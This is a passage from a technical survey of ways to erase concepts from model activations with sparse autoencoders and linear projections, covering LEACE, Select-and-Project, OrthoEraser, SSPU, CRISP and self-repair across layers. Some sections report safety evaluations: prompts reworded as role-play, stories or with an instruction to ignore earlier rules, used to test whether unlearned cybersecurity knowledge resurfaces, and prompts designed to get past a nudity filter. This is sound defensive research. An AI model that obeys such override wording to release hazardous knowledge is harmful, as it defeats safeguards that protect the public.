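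Measuring this gap takes only labelled texts and two averages. If the cosine similarity between $\delta$ and the removed direction is $c$, the part of $\delta$ that remains after the projection has $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the original length. At a cosine of 0.8, 60% of the length remains. The length alone doesn't determine how well a probe will do, because a small difference is easy to detect in a direction where activations otherwise vary little.

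### Erasing more with a smaller edit

Many edits meet the condition, and the method that the paper derives, also called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a concept with two values, its formula simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, which must be invertible here. The edit moves the activation along $\delta$ but uses a different vector, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, to measure how far. This makes it an oblique projection. An orthogonal projection uses the same vector for both jobs, which is simpler but usually deletes more than necessary.

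In the earlier two-feature example, $\delta$ is horizontal, and orthogonal projection removes 36% of the kept feature's signal. If the kept feature varies between tokens independently of the concept, LEACE instead replaces the horizontal coordinate with its best linear prediction from the vertical one. The vertical coordinate contains the kept feature but not the concept, so the prediction restores the kept feature's horizontal part without bringing the concept back.

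*LEACE* tests this on gender in the biographies, using the last layer of BERT, an older language model. Logistic regression probes trained on the edited activations predicted gender no better than guessing, while the accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the tags partly readable. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions. The condition above explains why INLP is slow, since a probe's weights point in a direction that detects the concept well, which is usually not the direction of $\delta$. An SAE's encoder direction is also used for detection, so projecting it out has the same weakness.

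### What survives linear erasure

Perfect linear erasure holds only on the data used to fit the edit, and only against linear probes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested both limits on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.54–0.55 on new data. Small neural networks trained on the edited activations could still recover the attribute, scoring 0.86–0.90.

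Linear erasure can also leave an attribute readable within subgroups. Suppose most nurses are women, and an edit gives men and women the same average activation while nurses still differ from professors on average. Women's average would normally lie closer to the nurses' average, so the edit has to shift women away from it relative to men in the same profession. A linear probe trained within one profession can detect that shift. He and colleagues prove that the attribute stays linearly readable in at least one subgroup whenever it is correlated with the task and the edit preserves a linear signal for the task.

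This may explain a result in the biographies experiment. The profession classifier's gender gap, a measure of how differently it recognises men and women in the same profession, fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after LEACE. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158, even though no linear probe could predict gender from them overall.

He and colleagues also measured how ignoring this correlation affects task performance. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a chest tube. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removes the difference in averages separately within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as it was after ordinary LEACE. When a removal must preserve a task, such as recognising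 professions, it is therefore worth calculating $\delta$ within each task group as well as overall.

Defeating nonlinear probes takes a much larger projection. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection to make the whole distribution of activations match between groups, not only the averages. They applied it to gender in the biographies, again using BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions:

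| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy of a retrained nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing gender prediction to near chance required deleting at least four-fifths of the dimensions, and profession accuracy fell by at least 14 percentage points. Projecting out a few SAE directions is unlikely to remove a concept as thoroughly unless the SAE has isolated it unusually well. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless detailed knowledge of how the data were generated is available.

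### Encoder and decoder projection compared

Let $e$ be a feature's encoder direction, $b$ its encoder constant and $d$ its unit-length decoder direction. The feature's score before the ReLU is $e \cdot h + b$. Projecting out the encoder direction gives

$$h' = h - \frac{e \cdot h}{e \cdot e}\,e, \qquad e \cdot h' + b = b$$

The score is now the same on every token, and the feature never fires if $b$ is at or below its threshold. Projecting out the decoder direction gives

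$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d, \qquad e \cdot h' + b = \bigl(e - (e \cdot d)\,d\bigr)\cdot h + b$$

This score is the same for every activation only if the vector in brackets is zero, which requires $e$ and $d$ to be parallel. At a cosine similarity of 0.57, the average mentioned earlier for SAEs trained on text embeddings, the bracketed vector is still 82% as long as $e$, so the feature can still respond to other components of the activation.

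Encoder projection has the opposite weakness, in that it stops the SAE from detecting the feature but leaves part of the feature's contribution in the activation. A feature with value $f$ adds $f\,d$ to the activation, and projecting out $e$ removes only the component along $e$. When the cosine between $d$ and $e$ is 0.57, 82% of the contribution's length remains, and a new probe may still find it.

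In the two-feature example, with the encoder $e = (0.9, -0.675)$ and the kept feature varying around an average of 5, the edits give:

| Edit | Concept present | Concept absent | Gap | Kept feature's signal that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7.5, 3.8) | (3, 3.8) | 4.5 | 100% |
| Decoder projection | (0, 3.8) | (0, 3.8) | 0 | 64% |
| Encoder projection | (4.52, 6.03) | (2.90, 3.87) | 2.7 | 100% |
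| LEACE | (5.25, 3.8) | (5.25, 3.8) | 0 | 100% |

The LEACE row assumes equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept. Encoder projection leaves the kept feature unchanged because this encoder is at right angles to it, but 60% of the gap remains. If the kept feature had the same value on every token, as in the original example, a retrained linear probe would still be right 98.8% of the time, as before the edit, because the projection shrinks the concept's signal and the noise by the same factor. Yet the concept's feature would never fire when checked with the SAE.

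The decoder direction is therefore the more natural one to project out to erase what a feature contributes, at least when that feature accounts for most of $\delta$. Projecting out the encoder direction is better for stopping the feature from firing when the SAE re-encodes the activation. Neither projection guarantees that the edited activation has zero covariance with the concept.

### Select-and-Project

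Encoder directions did better in the most detailed comparison of the two, though on a different measure. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) removed gender from the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, which lets people search for images with text. These embeddings are the model's final output, so no later layers could recompute gender. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the embeddings and tested the removal on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs.

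Their method, Select-and-Project, has three steps:

1. For each feature, compare the distribution of its scores on images of men with that on images of women. Keep the 16 features whose distributions differ most.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier to predict gender from these 16 scores. Use its weights $w_i$ to combine the encoder directions $e_i$ into one vector, $a = \sum_i w_i\,e_i$.
3. Project $a$ out of every image embedding.

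Bărbălau and colleagues call the combining step interpolation. They also tested projecting out all 16 directions without combining them, and doing the same with decoder directions. All the edits below use the same 16 features:

| Edit | Gender imbalance in search results (KL divergence) | AUROC for hair colour in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zero ablation | 0.061 | 0.528 |
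| Decoder projection, 16 directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Encoder projection, 16 directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Decoder projection, interpolated | 0.099 | 0.752 |
| Encoder projection, interpolated | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The KL divergence compares the shares of men and women among the top 500 search results with their shares in the whole dataset, and 0 means they match. The groups in the last column combine gender with hair colour. Zero ablation reduced the imbalance by almost half but made hair colour nearly unreadable in the worst group. Projecting out the encoder directions gave the most balanced results. Interpolation preserved almost all the hair colour information but removed less of the imbalance.

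Bărbălau and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE may learn one feature for "human and male" and another for "human and female", rather than a pure "male" feature. We can write the two encoder directions as $u + g$ and $u - g$, where $u$ stands for "human" and $g$ for gender. Projecting out both directions deletes both $u$ and $g$, and $u$ may include information about hair. A gender classifier gives the two features opposite weights, so $u$ cancels and only $g$ is projected out. Interpolation also reduces the number of deleted dimensions from up to 16 to one, which would help preserve hair colour even if this explanation were wrong.

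The paper's headline claim is a 3.2-fold improvement over the usual SAE method. That figure compares interpolated encoder projection with zero ablation of a different set of features, which were chosen by the weights of a linear probe and gave a divergence of 0.260. When both methods used the same 16 features, zero ablation gave more balanced results, and the advantage of interpolated projection was that it preserved hair colour better.

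The advantage of encoder over decoder directions is more robust. On FairFace, another face dataset, the divergence fell from 0.130 to 0.105 with decoder projection, 0.057 with zero ablation, and 0.042 with encoder projection.

None of this shows that gender became harder to read. CLIP ranks an image by how well its embedding aligns with the embedding $q$ of the search text. If differences in the embeddings' lengths don't matter, the average ranking advantage of one gender is

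$$q \cdot P\delta$$

where $P$ is the projection and $P\delta$ is the part of the gender difference that survives it. This can be zero because nothing survives, or because what survives is at right angles to the search text. In the second case, the search results are balanced, but a retrained probe could still identify gender from the same embeddings.

Bărbălau and colleagues also projected out the direction of a linear probe for gender trained directly on the embeddings. This increased the divergence from 0.114 for untouched embeddings to 0.146, so removing a direction that detects gender well can make the result worse. They attribute their own method's better result to its 16 selected features, which keep the classifier from using unrelated cues that correlate with gender.

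### Evidence from language models

Projecting out encoder directions has had little effect on what probes can detect in larger language models. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this intervention as a baseline for their own method. For each text, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction, took the 10 SAE features most active on it, and projected those features' encoder directions out of the vector representing the whole text. They then tested fixed probes for the text's sentiment, toxicity or news topic.

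On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell by at most 1.9% of its original value on any task. This is strong evidence of leakage, because a fixed probe still works only if the information is still there, and retraining the probe could only improve it. But Garg and colleagues chose features by how active they were on one word, so removing features chosen for their relation to the label might remove more of the information.

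On two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, losses ranged from zero to 82%. Large drops are harder to interpret. After the edit, the fixed probe for RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with only 22% accuracy. Reversing its answers would give 78% accuracy, so the sentiment was still readable.

No published study appears to have compared SAE projection with LEACE or INLP on the same activations using retrained probes. This test would take little compute, since all three edits apply to stored activations. It should include a LEACE edit fitted on the same labels used to choose the SAE features, because selecting features with labels and then ignoring $\delta$ may waste information. Until someone runs the test, the main argument for projecting out SAE directions is that people can inspect the features, not that projection removes more information than the other methods.

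### Sparing related content

Projection can also protect content that should stay. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) projects the removal step instead of the activation, so that the step doesn't move the activation along directions that matter for other content. The paper uses this method to stop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing nudity.

They first identify sensitive features, which fire more often and more strongly on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. Next, they set these to zero, run the edited activation through the SAE again and record which other features change most. They call these coupled features. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the coupled features' decoder directions, the edit is

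$$h' = h - \lambda\,(I - QQ^{\top})\sum_{i \in S} f_i\,d_i$$

where $S$ is the set of sensitive features. Without the matrix in brackets and with $\lambda = 1$, this would be zero ablation. Shi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3, because unwanted content remained at lower values and higher ones changed the rest of the image.

| Edit | Nudity detections on unsafe prompts | Match between image and prompt (CLIP score) | Shift from the original model's images (FID) |
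|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | |
| Direct suppression of sensitive features | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |
| OrthoEraser | 5 | 31.33 | 1.15 |

Ordinary images hardly changed. The figures for direct suppression are identical to those for an earlier method that the paper also tests, so the methods compared here may differ in more than the added projection. Prompts designed to get around safeguards still worked 34.6% of the time on one test set, down from 98.7%, and 2.7% of the time on another, down from 83.1%.

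Any part of the unwanted concept that lies along a protected direction survives the edit. In the two-feature example, protecting the kept feature's direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ preserves 2.7 of the original gap of 4.5, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The total gap is about 2.7 with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 3$ the edit overshoots in the unprotected direction, much like a negative clamp, and the gap grows to 6.6. An image generator can therefore stop showing the concept even though a probe detects it more easily than before.

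Shi and colleagues find the coupled features by running the encoder again, but they protect the decoder directions, so the coupled features' scores can still change. Keeping those scores fixed would require projecting the removal step off the encoder directions instead.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) poses a stricter version of the problem, which is to find the smallest edit that makes one concept's score exactly zero and leaves the scores for a list of other concepts unchanged. A concept's score is the dot product with its vector. If the vectors are linearly independent, the solution is to move along the part of the unwanted concept's vector that is perpendicular to all the others. With the two decoder directions from the example as concept vectors, this gives $(0, 9.43)$ when the concept is present and $(0, 6.05)$ when it is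 absent. The concept's score is zero on both tokens, but a probe on the vertical coordinate can still separate them.

### Using SAE directions to change the weights

None of these edits change the model's weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, instead use SAE directions to guide fine-tuning. Their method, SSPU, resembles RMU, which pushes activations on the text to be forgotten towards a random vector. They tested SSPU on gemma-2-2b-it with WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity counterpart of WMDP-Bio.

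To choose a layer, they steered the model away from selected features at six depths and picked layer 3, where accuracy on the WMDP-Cyber questions fell most. This sweep used the test questions and didn't measure whether the model kept its other skills, so it could favour a layer where steering does the most damage to the model overall.

They then selected two sets of features. The relevant set contains the features that fire most strongly on the forget text, chosen from those with a high ratio of forget to retain activation. The irrelevant set contains those that fire least on the forget text, such as features for profits or the name "Jones". QR decomposition, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular unit vectors, gives orthonormal bases $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$ for the decoder directions of the two sets.

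SSPU projects a random vector $r$ onto the irrelevant directions and scales it to a fixed length $\gamma$:

$$t = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}r}{\|U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}r\|}$$

Training then uses $t$ as the target in RMU's loss, with an added term that penalises weight changes outside the relevant directions:

$$\lambda \sum_p \bigl\|(I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})(p - p_0)\bigr\|^2$$

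where $p$ and $p_0$ are the new and original weights. This is a penalty rather than a strict limit, so some change outside those directions remains possible.

Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant directions as orthogonal to the relevant ones, but the procedure doesn't ensure this. It makes the vectors within each set perpendicular to each other, but not to those in the other set. They report using 1,024 features. If each set had that many vectors, pointing in random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, a vector in one set's span would have on average 44% of its squared length in the other's span. Projecting the relevant directions out of $t$ would easily fix this.

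| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.59% | 56.83% | 49.20% | 43.75% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 47.12% | 39.80% |
| Steering with one SAE feature, strength −200 | 29.94% | 35.79% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 48.47% | 42.08% |

SSPU brought the cybersecurity score down to about chance, 3.2 percentage points below RMU. It lost slightly more on MMLU than RMU did, and less on the other two tests of retained skills. Each method ran with a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable. Showing that the SAE directions caused the improvement would also require comparing them with random directions in the same procedure.

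The steering baseline is weak because it pushes along one feature at a strength that reduced two of the retained scores to zero, and it has no gate like the one in DSG. SSPU's large lead over it is therefore little evidence that SSPU would beat the best SAE edits that leave the weights unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also rewrote the questions as hypothetical scenarios, as role-play, as stories, and with an instruction to ignore all earlier rules. The SSPU model's accuracy stayed at or below 25% on all four versions. The steered model's accuracy rose from 29.94% to between 33% and 42%, even though steering had badly damaged its performance elsewhere. The steered model evidently still had some cybersecurity knowledge that the original wording of the questions had hidden.

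## Choosing the layer and the number of layers

The same edit can leave different traces of a concept depending on the layer. If a feature is removed early, later layers can reconstruct the concept from other directions or other tokens. Fewer layers remain to do this after a late removal, but by then the model has already used the concept.

### A small example

As a hypothetical example, suppose one token's activation holds the concept with a value of 4 along the target direction, which an SAE feature covers, and a copy with a value of 1 along a second direction that nobody has identified. The next layer adds twice the copy's value to the target direction and half of the target's value to a third direction, which later layers use to choose the answer.

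| Where someone sets the target to zero | Target after the next layer | Copy | Answer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Before the next layer | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After the next layer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The early removal keeps the concept out of the answer direction, but the next layer writes 2 units back into the target. The late removal clears the target, but by then the concept has already reached the answer direction. Removing at both layers clears the two columns but leaves the copy intact, so a probe can still read the concept, and a third layer could turn the copy into the target again.

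Removing both the target and its copy before the next layer would leave 0 in every column while editing only one layer. Editing several layers therefore partly substitutes for finding every direction that carries the concept. Finding them all is hard in a real model because attention may also have copied the concept to other tokens, where it can lie along different directions.

A probe at the edited layer can't detect this kind of return. *ESSI* (2026) removes concepts from an image generator with negative multiples of SAE features, much as SAeUron does. It uses the weakest edit for which a probe on the edited activations finds the concept in at most 5% of the image patches checked. The probe reads whole activations, so it can also detect the concept in features that were not selected for the edit. But later blocks of the generator and the text prompt can restore the concept, so *ESSI* evaluates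 removal on finished images.

### Self-repair

In the example, the next layer adds the same 2 units with or without an edit to the activation. Parts of real models can also change their output in response to an edit, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport someone plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt and measured how much every later layer added to the score of the model's original answer.

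*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after the edit. At middle depths, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

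McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training. This rules out dropout, an earlier explanation for backups, as a necessary cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families after removing single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. They used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their measure is

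$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

where both terms are changes caused by the removal. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

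Normalisation possibly accounted for 30% of the self-repair. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. For example, if an edit shortens an activation by 5%, everything left in it grows by about 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to SAE edits, although neither study tested them. If a zero ablation or projection shortens the activation, normalisation slightly amplifies any trace of the concept that the edit missed. A strong clamp lengthens the activation, so normalisation shrinks the original content instead. For example, adding 500 units at right angles to an activation of length 100 makes it about 510 long, and normalisation then shrinks all the original content to about a fifth of its usual size. This could be one way very strong clamps disrupt a model in general.

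### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair is not a reaction to damage. In their account, it comes from the later components mentioned earlier, which already push against the verdict in the intact model. The paper describes a later component's contribution to the model's true-or-false verdict as

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose introduced earlier: +1 in the unedited model and −1 when the edited component takes its value from the opposite case. A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and one with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay.

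Suppose a counterweight has an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −2. In the unedited model it contributes −1, which counts against the original verdict. At a dose of −1 it contributes 3, so the ablation adds 4 units of support for that verdict even though the component's rule has not changed. Zero-ablating an SAE feature that is inactive in the opposite case gives a dose of exactly −1.

Of 81 later directions that the edit could reach in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues classed 52 of these as counterweights and 16 as relays. This proportion may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In the cases they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two studies examined different components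 and tasks.

Their results also suggest a way to predict where an answer will come back. They compared the direction each later component reads with the direction the edited component writes. The better the two aligned, the stronger the measured coupling tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. An SAE feature also writes in a direction, so someone could rank later components the same way before choosing a second layer to edit, though nobody appears to have tested this.

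Self-repair can make a large internal change look small in a model's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied a task in which a model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the main heads for this task raised the contribution of known backup heads to 1.68 and that of the remaining heads to 0.39. The internal shift was much larger than the loss in performance.

However, backups do not always exist. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models use to tell living things from objects, then repeated the search that had found it. The second search found almost nothing that could do the same job, though it could have missed a backup that involves a much larger part of the model.

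These experiments removed layers, heads and neurons. McGrath and colleagues left open whether removing features also produces a Hydra effect, and no study has settled the question since. Self-repair is a plausible cause of leakage after SAE edits, but one has to test for it in each case.

### What the next layer does to an edit

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other even in unedited models. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the vectors that consecutive layers add to the residual stream have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show it.

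Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer causes the next layer's behaviour by rescaling the first layer's contribution before the next layer read it. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, particularly early in the model, and so restored part of it. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that a separate form of self-repair may be responsible.

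They also measured the next layer's response to small changes in different directions. If an edit moves the activation by $\Delta$ along a direction with response $\kappa$, the movement along that direction after the next layer is about

$$(1 + \kappa)\,\Delta$$

Among the strongest directions in a layer's contribution, many had a $\kappa$ near −1 and others were near 0.5. Subtracting 4 along a direction with $\kappa$ near −1 has almost no lasting effect, because the next layer adds about 4 back. If $\kappa$ is near 0.5, the next layer subtracts about 2 more, for a total change of about −6.

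The formula is a linear approximation, so it may not hold for large edits. The correction starts to weaken once a layer's contribution more than doubles. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering often needs extreme values, and that directions the next layer leaves unchanged may be better targets, but they tested neither idea. Anyone planning a removal can measure the effect directly by comparing the edited and unedited activations one layer later. If most of the edit is gone along the target direction, moving it to the next layer may work better than making it stronger.

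### Following a feature from layer to layer

Editing several layers requires a list of features for each one. Laptev and colleagues built such lists for Gemma 2 2B without running any text through the model. They took the decoder direction of a feature at a layer's output and found the most similar decoder direction in three other SAEs, which were for the previous layer's output, the same layer's attention output and the same layer's MLP output.

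A close match with only the previous layer suggests that the model carried the feature forward, while one with only the attention or MLP part suggests that the feature is new at this layer. Repeating the comparison from layer to layer produces a flow graph that traces a concept through the model.

One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs traces the theme of particle physics across layers. At layer 7, the theme's feature has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a feature of that layer's MLP but 0.30 with its best match at layer 6. At layer 17, the two similarities are 0.79 and 0.48. The researchers think the MLP adds new meaning to the theme at both layers. If so, the MLP at layer 7 would still write much of the theme after its feature was removed at layer 6.

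They tested such links by removing the matched earlier features and checking whether the later feature still fired. In most cases it stopped only when they removed all its active matches together, from the previous layer, attention and the MLP. Often it kept firing even with no known source left active. This is the most direct evidence that SAE features can return by other routes, although it covers only single tokens at layers 6, 12 and 18. Some of the remaining activity could come from the mismatch between encoder and decoder directions, which can keep a feature firing after its own removal.

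Flow graphs may also help predict side effects. In earlier work, strongly boosting a layer-12 feature for London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. In that feature's flow graph, the matching features at earlier layers relate to fashion.

### One layer or all layers up to it

Laptev and colleagues then used flow graphs to suppress a theme in generated text. They started with ten features related to physics, mostly from layers 18 to 24, and added related features from the graphs. The model continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for up to 96 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated each text for scientific content and coherence. The overall score is

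$$(1 - \text{topic presence}) \times \text{coherence}$$

with both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A text with a topic presence of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.9 scores 0.72. A text that avoids the topic completely but has a coherence of only 0.6 scores 0.60.

Editing the matched features at every layer up to a given one scored higher than editing only those at that layer. Adding the matched features to the original ten also made the result less sensitive to the strength of the edit. When only one layer was edited, the best layer depended on the strength, so a search over layers at one strength could pick the wrong layer.

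Laptev and colleagues conclude that several small edits may be better than one large one, because a large edit moves the activation further from its normal range. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading out the edit, because at the same strength setting, editing all layers up to a given one changes more features than editing one layer, so the total edit is also larger. A stricter test would make the same total change to the activations in both cases.

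The evidence is also narrow. The suppression test used one theme and one prompt. It measured generated text, so it concerns behaviour (level 2) and doesn't show whether a probe could still find the theme. The coherence rating is the only measure of side effects, and a model that had lost knowledge it should have kept could still write coherently about other subjects.

### How edits at several layers interfere

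Each SAE after the first edit reads activations that the edit has changed. In the small example, the target has a value of 6 at the second layer in an unedited run, but only 2 after the first edit. Subtracting the recorded 6 there would leave −4, an accidental negative clamp. The second edit should therefore use feature values from a run with the first edit active.

Recomputing the values solves only part of the problem, because the altered activations can still drift from the data the later SAE was trained on. Keeping the reconstruction error limits this drift, since the edit at each layer then changes only the selected features.

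*ReSAE* shows how much a model's prediction loss can rise without that precaution. It replaces whole activations in Gemma-2-9B with SAE reconstructions at four, five or seven layers. With ordinary SAEs, the loss rose by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the spacing of the layers.

A second cause of interference is duplication. The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained separately at different layers learn much of the same content several times. *ReSAE* tries to avoid this by fitting a linear map, with matrix $A$ and constant $c$, that predicts a later activation $h_2$ from an earlier one $h_1$. The later SAE then trains only on what the map can't predict:

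$$r = h_2 - (A\,h_1 + c)$$

In the small example, such a map would predict the target's new value exactly, because the new value equals the old value plus twice the copy. The later SAE would have nothing left to learn about the concept, and removing the concept would depend on finding both the target and the copy at the earlier layer.

These modified SAEs roughly halved the damage in Gemma-2-9B, to between 0.74 and 1.09. When each one read activations from an unedited run, the loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.06. Altered inputs therefore seem to cause most of the damage. Part of the difference comes from the test itself, though, because writing a reconstruction of the clean activation into the stream also removes errors from earlier layers.

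*ReSAE* measures interference with a quantity it calls overinteraction. Let $\Delta_S$ be the rise in loss from replacing activations at all the layers in a set $S$, and $\Delta_{\ell}$ the rise from replacing only layer $\ell$. Then

$$\mathrm{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\ell}$$

If two replacements degrade the model by 0.3 each on their own and by 0.4 together, overinteraction is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Ordinary SAEs in Pythia-1.4B had strongly negative values, so the damage from separate layers overlapped, and testing one layer at a time is a poor guide to the effect of editing several. *ReSAE*'s values were much closer to zero when 80 or more features were active per token.

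### More features at more layers

*ReSAE* also reports two ablation tests, SCR and TPP, across several layers. SCR measures whether an ablation repairs a biased classifier, and TPP measures whether it lowers the accuracy of the targeted probe without affecting others. Under a global budget, $n$ features are ablated in total, regardless of layer, while under a per-layer budget, $n$ are ablated at each layer, or $4n$ in total across the four layers used in Pythia-1.4B.

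The SCR scores for Pythia-1.4B depended on the type of SAE, the budget and the number of features active per token:

| SAEs and budget | 40 active | 80 active | 160 active | 320 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, global | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| *ReSAE*, global | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Ordinary, per layer | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| *ReSAE*, per layer | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

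Ordinary SAEs did better in all eight comparisons. Ablating four times as many features gave a worse repair with either type of SAE. Several scores in the table are negative, meaning the classifier became less accurate at its intended task than it had been with the bias.

*ReSAE* mostly did better on TPP. In Pythia-1.4B with the per-layer budget, it did better below 320 active features per token, and the two types tied at 320. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored higher with the per-layer budget (0.252 against 0.220) but slightly lower with the global one (0.118 against 0.121).

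For ordinary SAEs in Gemma-2-9B, moving from the global to the per-layer budget raised the TPP score from 0.121 to 0.220. Wider ablation removed more of the targeted signal in that model, but in Pythia-1.4B it spoiled the repair of the classifier. The results come from different models, but could both be explained by features at the extra layers carrying useful information as well as the unwanted attribute. SHIFT drew on many places in the model and avoided this problem because a person checked every feature, so adding layers automatically without that check is riskier.

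### CRISP

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) suppress features at several layers by changing the model's weights. At each chosen layer, they rank features by how many more times each fires on forget text than on retain text. From the top-ranked features, they keep those whose total activation is at least three times as high on the forget text.

The method then fine-tunes layers 3 to 9 with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Training weakens the selected features on text the model should forget and keeps activations close to their original values on text it should retain. A further loss term uses 20 harmless sentences about the subject to keep the model's writing fluent. For biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the selected features come from every second layer between 4 and 28. Layers after 9 keep their original weights, so features there can weaken only through changes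 in the activations coming from earlier layers.

The part of the training loss that removes knowledge is the average of

$$a_i + \lambda\,\bar a$$

over selected features and forget tokens, where $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $\bar a$ the mean activation of all features on that token. The second term lowers the SAE's activity as a whole, so the method suppresses more than the selected features.

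Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and another fine-tuning method, trying 200 settings for each. They chose the settings on half of the questions and reported results on the other half. For biology, the results were:

| Model | Method | WMDP-Bio | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No edit | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
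| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No edit | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP's clearest advantage is in ordinary biology, where it lost less than 3 percentage points in either model, while RMU lost 6.5 to 9. RMU removed slightly more of the target knowledge from Gemma, and CRISP removed more from Llama. Fluency, which a language model rated on text about the subject, fell with both methods. When asked to continue a sentence about viral replication, Llama produced a string of repeated words after RMU but still wrote coherently about viral proteins after CRISP.

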